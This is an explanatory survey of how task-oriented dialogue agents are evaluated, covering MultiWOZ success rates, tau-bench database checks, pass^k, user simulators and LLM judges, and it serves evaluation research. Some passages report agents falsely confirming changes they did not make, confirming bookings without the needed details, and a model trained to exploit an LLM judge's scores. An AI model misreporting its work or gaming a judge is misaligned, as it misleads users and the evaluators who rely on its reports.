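The usual outcome scores on MultiWOZ, inform rate and success rate, need no human ratings because each recorded conversation comes with the goal given to the crowd worker who played the user. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) defines both scores. A dialogue counts towards the inform rate if, in every domain of the goal, the last restaurant, hotel or train the system offered meets the user's constraints. It counts towards the success rate if the system also mentioned every detail the goal told the user to ask for, such as a phone number.

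Systems in these tests write placeholders such as NAME instead of real names, so the scoring program has to work out which restaurant a reply refers to. Whenever a reply contains NAME, the program searches the database using the system's own record of what the user wants. Let $E_m$ be the entries from the last such search in domain $m$, $G_m$ the entries that meet the goal, $R$ the details the user needs and $P$ the details the system gave. In Nekvinda and Dušek's version,

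$$\text{inform}=\prod_m \mathbf{1}[E_m\neq\emptyset \text{ and } E_m\subseteq G_m]\qquad\qquad \text{success}=\text{inform}\times\mathbf{1}[R\subseteq P]$$

In one example conversation, a user wants to find a cheap Chinese restaurant and get its address and postcode. The system is UBAR, which is built on the language model GPT-2. Four restaurants in the database match.

| User | Recorded assistant | UBAR | Restaurants in UBAR's search | Details given so far |
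|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for cheap Chinese food | Suggests Charlie Chan, in the centre, and offers to book | Says how many there are and asks about the area | None, because the reply names no restaurant | None |
| Accepts the booking and asks for the address | Gives the address and asks for the day, time and party size | Says it has booked NAME and gives ADDRESS | 3 | Address |
| No longer wants a booking; asks for the postcode and area | Gives the postcode | Gives NAME, AREA and POSTCODE | 3 | Address, postcode |

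UBAR's search finds the three restaurants that are cheap, Chinese and in the centre. All three are among the four that qualify, so the dialogue counts towards the inform rate. UBAR also gives both details, so the dialogue counts towards the success rate too.

A real customer might disagree that the task was done, because UBAR generates a booking confirmation without having the day, the time or the number of people. Neither rate penalises this. The conversation also depends on the supplied history. The user accepts an offer that UBAR never made, and UBAR's information about the centre came from the recorded assistant's suggestion of Charlie Chan.

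A system can also earn credit for giving details before the user asks for them. In another sample, a user wants an expensive restaurant in the centre, and a system called LAVA immediately gives an address, a postcode and a phone number. LAVA had the highest success rate of the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek tested, at 93.5%, compared with 90.9% for the recorded human assistants. Yet its replies to the whole test set contained only 708 different three-word sequences, while the human replies contained 25,212.

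### Thirteen systems, rescored

Nekvinda and Dušek found that developers had calculated these rates with different scripts. Suppose a user wants a cheap restaurant, but the system leaves price out of its search and gets ten results, two of them cheap. Under the definition above, the dialogue fails. Some scripts pass it because the ten include at least one suitable restaurant. Others pick one of the ten at random, so the dialogue passes one time in five.

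The researchers rescored all 13 systems with a single script, under both the strict definition and a lenient one. The lenient definition accepts any overlap between the search results and the goal, and ignores the system's other search terms once the record of the user's wishes contains a name. The table gives success rates for eight of the systems. Four of them receive the correct record of the user's wishes at every turn, and the other four have to work it out.

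| System | Receives the correct record | Published | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | No | 81.8% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| SOLOIST | No | 72.9% | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| AuGPT | No | 72.9% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| DAMD | No | 60.4% | 47.6% | 63.0% |
| UniConv | Yes | 76.3% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| SFN | Yes | 72.1% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| HDSA | Yes | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| LAVA | Yes | 94.8% | 93.5% | 95.9% |

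Under the new scoring script, UBAR falls from its published nine-point lead over SOLOIST to two points behind, partly because UBAR's developers had used some of the recorded answers during scoring. UniConv falls from seven points above HDSA to 21 below. DAMD is poor at tracking what users want, which lenient scoring hides. HDSA gained at least partly because the new script recognises different spellings of the same database value, such as "4pm" and "16:00".

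BLEU varied too, because each team used its own placeholders in the reference responses. Changing the placeholder style moved a system's score by up to two points and sometimes changed the systems' ranking. Nekvinda and Dušek released their script so that later papers could use the same one.

Using the same script for every system makes the rates comparable, but it doesn't show how a system would handle a live conversation. Only two of the 13 papers had people evaluate full dialogues, and Takanobu and colleagues had already found that a system can succeed far more often on recorded histories than in its own conversations.

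### Checking the database after a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) replaces the recorded history with a language model that plays a customer, following written instructions the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

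In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her the most money, and she wants to know the savings either way. The correct database therefore shows one change, the return of the bottle to a particular credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

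$$r=r_{\text{database}}\times r_{\text{information}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes, as long as it makes the right change and mentions both figures.

Each set of instructions has to lead to a single correct database, so the task writers must specify every choice in advance. If they leave out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer may pick a different one on each run. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task at least 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and inspected those it rarely or never solved. Even so, when they examined 40 failures by GPT-4o, four came from typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed.

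GPT-4o did best of the 12 models in the original paper, with a success rate of 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. In 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reported results for GPT-5.2 on all 165 tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customers and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The 2026 paper notes that a 2025 audit found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version, so the exact percentages may be off.

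A weakness of this scoring rule is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. If the company's policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an inactive agent fails only if it also had to supply some information.

Newer tests extend the method. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also operate tools, like a caller to technical support changing settings on her own phone. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to open-ended conversations, where there is no database to check, so a language model decides whether the user reached her goal. The result depended heavily on how the researchers described the simulated users. GPT-5.5 completed 77% of the goals with one collection of user descriptions and about 53% with another.

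### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail when another customer asks for the same thing. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task several times and report pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks:

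$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75% on that task. Two runs can be chosen from the eight in 28 ways, and 15 of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Pass^4 is 21%, and pass^8 is zero. Programmers often use pass@k, which is easier to satisfy because it requires only one success in $k$ runs. That makes sense if someone can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, but a customer can't go back and choose a better run after the agent has cancelled their flight by mistake.

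Pass^k distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and never the rest, while another has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both have a pass^1 of 60%. Pass^8 is still 60% for the consistent agent but only $0.6^8$, or 1.7%, for the erratic one. GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%, so it was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

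The simulated customer contributes to this variation. In the original tests, Yao and colleagues set the randomness of word choice to zero for the agent and one for the customer, so much of the difference between runs probably began with the customer phrasing something differently or revealing details in another order. A real agent has to cope with such differences, but a low pass^k can also mean that the simulated customer sometimes strayed from its instructions.

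### What a correct database can hide

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks and still behave badly, for example by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm it. The table shows a database check of the earlier booking, with Da Marco as the stored answer.

| What the agent does (invented) | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the party size three times, then books the right table | Pass | Two needless questions |
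| Is rude to the user, then books the right table | Pass | She may never use the service again |
| Books the right table and says that the restaurant has parking, which is false | Pass | The false statement, because it changes nothing in the database |
| Books the right table before the user has agreed | Pass | The missing consent |
| Books Bella Roma, which the user would like just as much | Fail | The second acceptable outcome |

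An evaluator can count turns to detect needless questions, as PARADISE does, but rudeness and false statements require someone to read the conversation.

The last row has the same problem as a single reference response. If $m$ final databases would satisfy the user equally well and the test stores only one, an agent that picks one at random with equal probability passes one time in $m$ on average. The inform rate avoids this by accepting any entry that meets the constraints. *τ-bench* avoids it by giving the customer enough preferences to leave only one right answer, so it cannot include a customer who says that either restaurant is fine. A test could instead store the user's constraints and accept every database that satisfies them. PARADISE has the opposite problem. Walker and colleagues concede that their success measure gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of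 a slow one.

Users' own reports often disagree with the database check. In the 2026 tests of GPT-5.2, people role-played the customers in 495 conversations and then said whether the agent had completed the task. They were about as likely to report success when the conversation failed the check as when it passed. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed.

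The check may have been right in some of those cases. The participants could not inspect the database, so they may have believed an agent that confirmed a change it had not made. Some of the failures they reported may also have been refusals that the airline's or shop's rules required. An evaluator who wants to know both whether users think their task was done and whether the final database is correct has to collect user reports as well as check the database.

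### When the user is a program

A simulated user can make a good agent fail by leaving out a requirement, or make a weak one succeed by volunteering everything the agent needs. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and varied only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake such a nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

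The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o on both sides and picked three that had succeeded in none of the runs, three that had succeeded in one, and so on up to five. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks. If $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

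$$\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% that the choice of tasks implies for the simulated customer. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%.

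Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so the agent would probably have solved some of the "impossible" tasks in a second round of simulation too. The error at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks.

The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for white American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. The gap in success rates remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

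The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people playing customers. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they blamed the person playing the customer, often for misunderstanding something or skipping an instruction. Role-play may have caused some of these failures, since someone who really wants to return two items is less likely to forget one of them. The lower success rate with people is therefore also an imperfect measure of how the agent would do with real customers.

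*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures how simulated customers differ from people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite phrases such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. The agent had a higher success rate when most general-purpose models played the customer than when people did.

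### Making simulators more lifelike

Asking a model to behave more like a person may not make it do so. The same researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back after mistakes. On 50 tasks, it used polite phrases in 28% of its turns, down from 44%, as intended. But its success rates moved further from the human ones, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

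Training works better but involves a trade-off. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose assistants stick to the user's task but sound artificial, while models trained on real users' messages sound natural but forget parts of the task. They trained their own model, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the task's details and for fooling a program that tries to tell simulated users from real ones. They retrained that program regularly so that UserLM-2.0 could not rely on a single trick.

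In this evaluation, a conversation is valid if the simulator conveys at least 80% of the task's details, ends the conversation properly, avoids obvious faults such as switching roles, and fools at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met these criteria in 46.2% of its conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol, which was only given instructions, fooled a detector 10.2% of the time. Conveying 80% of the details may not be enough for a booking, because a simulator that conveys four out of five requirements but omits the party size can still lead a flawless agent to book the wrong table.

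Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small language models on about 88,000 real technical-support chats from a telecom company. They then had each model write whole conversations, playing both the customer and the assistant. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations, some of them real, and cast 333 votes on which was more realistic. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Real conversations scored 1111, the best of the trained models (a version of Qwen2.5) 1103, and GPT-4o mini 845. By the usual Elo formula, a volunteer would pick a real conversation as more realistic than one by Qwen about 51% of the time, and than one by GPT-4o mini about 82% of the time.

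A program trained to detect simulated conversations still identified Qwen's with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each conversation may look plausible on its own while the collection lacks the variety of real customers. This matters if the missing customers are the ones an assistant handles badly. The study also rated the conversations' coherence and how well the models followed their instructions, but it did not test whether an assistant succeeds as often with simulated customers as with real ones.

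Developers often need only to know which of several assistants is best, and a simulator that gets their success rates wrong might still rank them correctly. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got an assistant's help with a maths problem or with writing a document, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o then took the users' place in new conversations, and a language model rated the assistants. The researchers averaged each assistant's ratings by maths difficulty level or document type, which gave 27 averages per task. The Spearman correlation between the simulated and human averages was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When GPT-4o also received a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences and writing style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

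These figures are encouraging, but the profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. A developer testing a new assistant would have to use profiles from earlier users, which might work less well. Neither task involves a database, and both comparisons use ratings of the assistant instead of completed bookings. *Lost in Simulation* and the study with GPT-5.2 use a database, but each had people talk to only one agent, so they cannot show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly.

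*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends a test of moderate cost in which researchers use simulated users to compare all the agents, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

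## Trained metrics and language models as judges

A person reading a conversation can notice things that database checks and matching miss, such as a rude reply or a sensible question that the recorded assistant didn't ask. Researchers have tried to automate that reading, first by training metrics on human ratings and more recently by prompting large language models.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

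Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, introduced a trained metric called ADEM. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some from three programs and some from people, and had crowd workers rate how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. A neural network turns the dialogue history, the reference response and the system's reply into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{y}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. The score is

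$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbf{h}^{\top}M\hat{\mathbf{y}}+\mathbf{y}^{\top}N\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that put the scores on the 1-to-5 scale. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the scores close to the human ratings. The term with $M$ measures how well the reply suits the history, and the term with $N$ measures how well it fits the reference. A reply can therefore score well without sharing any words with the reference.

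On 616 test replies, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version that used the dialogue history but no reference response reached 0.37, and one that used only the reference reached 0.35.

Developers need a metric that works on new systems, but ADEM did worse on them. When Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of the training data and tested ADEM on that source, the average correlation was 0.15. Some decline is expected because replies from a single source vary less in quality. But for one of the programs, the correlation was only 0.03.

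ADEM also avoids extreme scores, because its training penalises the square of each error. If a reply is equally likely to have been rated 1 or 5, predicting 3 minimises the expected penalty. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran the metric on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave them an average of 2.75, both as written and with their words in reverse order. Repeating the user's own words scored 3.03, and the stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored 3.18, whatever the conversation was about.

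The formula explains part of this. Once the history and the reference are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, so a bad reply whose numbers lie halfway between those of two good replies must get a score halfway between theirs.

Newer trained metrics can learn from the judgments of language models instead of people. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) trains a metric this way and tests it against human ratings, including those that five experts each gave to 600 everyday conversations. Such a metric may inherit the mistakes of the models it learned from.

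### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. A developer writes a prompt that contains the conversation, a question about it, the possible answers and the required answer format. A program then extracts the score from the model's output. This step can fail when the output's formatting varies. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) lost 36.6% of their judges' scores this way in *GAUGE* until they wrote a more tolerant program.

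A judge can assess one reply, one request or the whole conversation. In *ToolTurns*, the judge decides whether the agent fully resolved each request and, in separate calls, rates the whole conversation for correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. Correctness makes up 30% of the combined score. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a three-point scale for naturalness and describes each point in words. The lowest point is for an agent that is hard to understand or may frustrate a user.

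A judge can also compare two conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked judges which of two assistants the user would probably find more satisfying, and allowed ties. In the prompt, they told the judges to ignore task success, which was measured separately, and not to favour shorter conversations.

In the Australian restaurant example, suppose the judge sees the typed request and the reply asking about the part of town, and rates how well the reply advances the search. The judge can give the reply full marks because nothing in the prompt makes confirming the cuisine the only right answer. It should give "Goodbye" the lowest rating, whereas exact matching gives both replies zero. If the prompt includes the fact that the request came through an unreliable speech recogniser, the judge could reasonably rate confirming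 the cuisine higher.

Giving the judge the reference response can help or harm, depending on the instructions. A judge told to rate similarity to the recorded confirmation should give the question a low score, as BLEU does, but it can still give the question credit if it is allowed to treat the confirmation as one example of a good reply.

The judge also needs the database results, because without them it cannot tell whether a phone number belongs to Da Marco or Bella Roma. Early judges often missed even errors that were evident from the conversation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced errors into replies and checked whether the judges' ratings reflected them. ChatGPT detected 16% of swapped names and 10% of contradictions, and PaLM 2 detected 39% and 53%. Those models are long out of date, but developers can run the same test on a current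 judge.

### Checking judges against people

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues studied a setting close to the booking example, using language models to play both sides of 9,000 conversations about restaurants and hotels. The simulated users had personality traits, such as being anxious or disagreeable. Some assistants received no information about the trait, some received instructions to adapt to the user's behaviour, and some received the trait itself. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared the assistants in pairs.

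To validate the judges, people compared 175 of the pairs, with two people for each pair. The table shows how often two raters made the same choice, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. The judge figures are averages over the two judges.

| | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (0.337) | 47.4% (0.189) |
| Neither rater chose a tie | 76.3% (0.525) | 65.1% (0.304) |

Ties account for most of the difference between the rows. People chose a tie in 22% of their ratings, whereas Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. A judge that never chooses a tie can agree with at most 78% of the human ratings. If it agrees with 76.3% of the ratings that aren't ties, its overall agreement is about 59.5%, almost exactly the observed figure.

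It may seem odd that people agreed with the judges more often than with one another. This can happen if people's choices are noisy. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular conversation with probability $p$. Two people then make the same choice with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which equals 65.1% when $p$ is about 77.5%. Even a judge that always picked the more popular conversation would agree with a single person only 77.5% of the time. The judges' 76.3% is therefore close to the best possible result, although the small sample makes both figures uncertain.

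These people were observers guessing what a simulated user would have liked, and, like the judges, they were told to ignore task success. The study shows that the judges can stand in for such observers, but not that real users would agree with either group.

King and Flanigan tested judges on longer conversations in which coding agents had to find out from a simulated user what was wrong with a program. They rated 360 conversations, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent design, and compared their ratings with Gemma 4's. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Agreement may have been lower on coherence because rating it requires considering the logic of a whole conversation.

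The judge was better at ranking systems. It put all 42 pairs in the right order for naturalness and 84.3% of 51 pairs for coherence. The 12 systems form 66 pairs, but the researchers counted only those whose human ratings differed significantly, which left out the closest and hardest comparisons.

More specific questions tend to produce higher agreement. In *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges labelled conversations in which a user pursues several goals at once, such as booking a flight and a dinner that depends on the arrival time. One of the researchers reviewed 2,880 of these decisions and agreed with 94.0%. Agreement was 95.3% on whether the conversation supported an unprompted suggestion by the assistant, but 81.6% on whether that suggestion was beneficial. Only one person reviewed the decisions, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would also have disagreed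 with the judges.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gives graders written criteria for each conversation. Six judges agreed with human graders at kappas of 0.77 to 0.87, far above the 0.34 for general satisfaction in the restaurant and hotel study.

The choice of statistic can also change which system a judge appears to rate more reliably. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), which covers emotional-support conversations, a judge gave the same rating as people in 86.7% of cases for one system and 70% for another, but weighted kappa was only 0.19 for the first and 0.57 for the second. People had rated nearly all of the first system's replies highly, so a judge could agree with them most of the time by always giving a high rating.

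Some qualities are hard to judge even with a reference. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, asked judges to compare a generated reply with what a person had actually said next. On 50 examples, the scores of their strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. Judging intention may require knowing why the person spoke, which is often unclear from a short transcript.

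### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

All these studies use human ratings as the standard. Bodhwani and colleagues also checked whether the ratings from people and from language-model judges matched what the agent had done.

They built 25 agents from 13 language models by six developers, using most of the models at two randomness settings. The agents handled shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench in about 3,700 conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. The objective reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, again came mainly from a program that checked the final database. For some shop tasks, a language model also checked the agent's statements, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

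Language-model judges scored each conversation from 1 to 7 with two different prompts. In one, the judge played a shopper, saw only the messages a customer would see, and rated how the conversation felt. In the other, it played an operations supervisor, saw the customer's goal and every database call, and gave priority to whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the task.

Three people also rated 150 conversations without knowing which had succeeded. These came from a separate set in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately impaired, for example by cutting conversations short. The table compares the failure rate among conversations rated at least 5 with the rate in the whole group. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing would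 give 0.50.

| Rater | Failed, all conversations | Failed, rated 5 or higher | Success rated above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Judge as shopper | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Judge as supervisor | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

People's satisfaction with a conversation did not usefully predict whether the agent had done the task (correlation −0.15). Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.09.

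In one conversation, a customer asks to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple shirt. The agent reports that it has made both changes, but it has left one of the orders unchanged. The customer leaves satisfied. People gave the conversation an average of 5.5, and the judge gave it 7 with either prompt. The supervisor prompt included the database calls, so a judge can miss a failure even when it has the evidence.

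In a more extreme example, one crippled agent configuration stopped after six steps and completed none of its tasks. Its human satisfaction rating was 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard configuration, which completed 67% of its tasks. Each message looked helpful, and the conversation ended before the customer could discover that the task had not been done.

The result is less surprising given the human panel's instructions, which were to rate the feeling of being served and included a warning that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The panel also could not see the database. The experiment therefore does not show that people would misjudge success if someone asked them about it and gave them the evidence. A correct refusal under company policy can also leave a customer unhappy.

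Only 40 of the 150 conversations had a satisfaction rating of at least 5, and 23 of those 40 failed (95% confidence interval for the failure rate: about 42% to 71%). The correlation over all 150 conversations is stronger evidence. Its interval, about −0.30 to 0.01, makes a useful positive relationship unlikely in this sample.

Bodhwani and colleagues report similar failures in maths tutoring, where 12 of 31 conversations that users rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. In one conversation, which the user rated 10, the tutor correctly worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The researchers compare the failure rate with a 20% limit for an acceptable test. They do not compare it with the failure rate in lower-rated conversations, so this part of the study does not show that the ratings were uninformative.

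### Is agreement with people the right test?

Researchers usually consider a metric valid if it agrees with human ratings. The judges in *GAUGE* were excellent by that standard. Claude Opus 4.8's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human satisfaction ratings, about as high as the correlation between human raters. A developer could have validated such a judge against human ratings and then used it to approve agents that fail most of their tasks.

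Agreement with people therefore validates a metric only for the quality they rated. Satisfaction matters in its own right, but a metric meant to measure completed bookings has to agree with a record of completed bookings. Likewise, only a comparison with outcomes, like the one Takanobu and colleagues made for BLEU, can show whether per-response accuracy predicts task success.

Other studies also find that conversation quality and task completion can diverge. In *ToolTurns*, the rankings of nine agents by conversation quality and by resolved requests had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23, even though the quality score included correctness. King and Flanigan saw no clear relationship between naturalness and the share of software problems solved. In *ATOD*, the correlations of relevance and coherence ratings with goal completion ranged from −0.11 to 0.22. This result is weaker evidence because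 more than 90% of the goals with a final result had succeeded, which left little variation to explain.

The restaurant and hotel study suggests that an assistant can gain approval by becoming more agreeable, even as it becomes less reliable. For simulated users with an open, curious personality, judges preferred the assistant with information about that trait to the one without it by 82% to 17%. But they rated its truthfulness lower, at 3.95 out of 5 compared with 4.56.

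*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* reports a close link between dialogue ratings and goal completion, which seems to contradict all this. But its annotators judged goal completion from the conversation, so a false confirmation could raise both ratings.

### From single conversations to rankings

In *GAUGE*, the supervisor prompt's ranking of the 25 agents closely matched the objective reward (Spearman correlation 0.94). When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher in less than 1% of pairs. The shopper prompt did so in only about 10% of pairs, although its scores could not separate successful conversations from failed ones. Averaging scores over many conversations can reveal large differences between agents that cannot be seen in a single conversation.

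When two agents were less than ten points apart, the supervisor prompt ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. Developers often have to choose between agents this close. Some of these mistakes may be in the objective ranking instead, because each agent's measured success rate had a standard error of three to six points.

### Biases and remedies

A judge can give high scores to long replies that people dislike. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to maximise a judge's scores for similarity of meaning and completeness. The scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying. But when two people compared 100 of its replies with what a person had said, they never preferred the model's reply. Before training, its win rate had been 36.5%. The trained model wrote long monologues, repeated what the other speaker had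 said, and offered several alternative replies in brackets. When length was scored directly, the model exploited the judge in other ways. These tactics worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, but it was too expensive to use during training.

Judges may also favour whichever conversation comes first. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues randomise the order of each pair, which keeps this bias from benefiting one system overall but does not correct individual choices. A developer can have the judge compare every pair in both orders and count a tie if its choice changes. *Mem-PAL* (2025) reports that two students called more ties than an LLM judge did on 80 pairs of conversations. For judges that score each conversation separately, it proposes treating small differences in score as ties.

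Judges can favour models from their own developer too. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. Claude may have been generous to Claude agents, GPT-5.5 may have been harsh to them, or both. Both judges still ranked OpenAI agents in the top three places, although a Claude agent had the highest success rate. As a precaution, *Audio MultiChallenge* does not use the models under test as judges.

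Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, found that three judges agreed in 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties, but such agreement can include shared mistakes. When Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four judges, the error on close pairs stayed at 31% because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.

Another test, which was free to run, checked only whether the conversation reached a normal end. It detected agents that had been cut off, but 96.5% of the 25 agents' failed conversations ended normally. Giving the judge the goal and the database calls was more useful, but the supervisor prompt also changed the question, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence.

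Letting the judge abstain did reduce errors. In the restaurant and hotel study, agreement with people rose from 76.3% to 83.2% on pairs where both judges made the same choice. In *GAUGE*, declining to rank agents when the difference in their scores could be due to chance cut the error on close pairs to 14.8%. But this left more than half of the close pairs unranked, and a developer would still have to check whether the agents in those pairs had completed their tasks.
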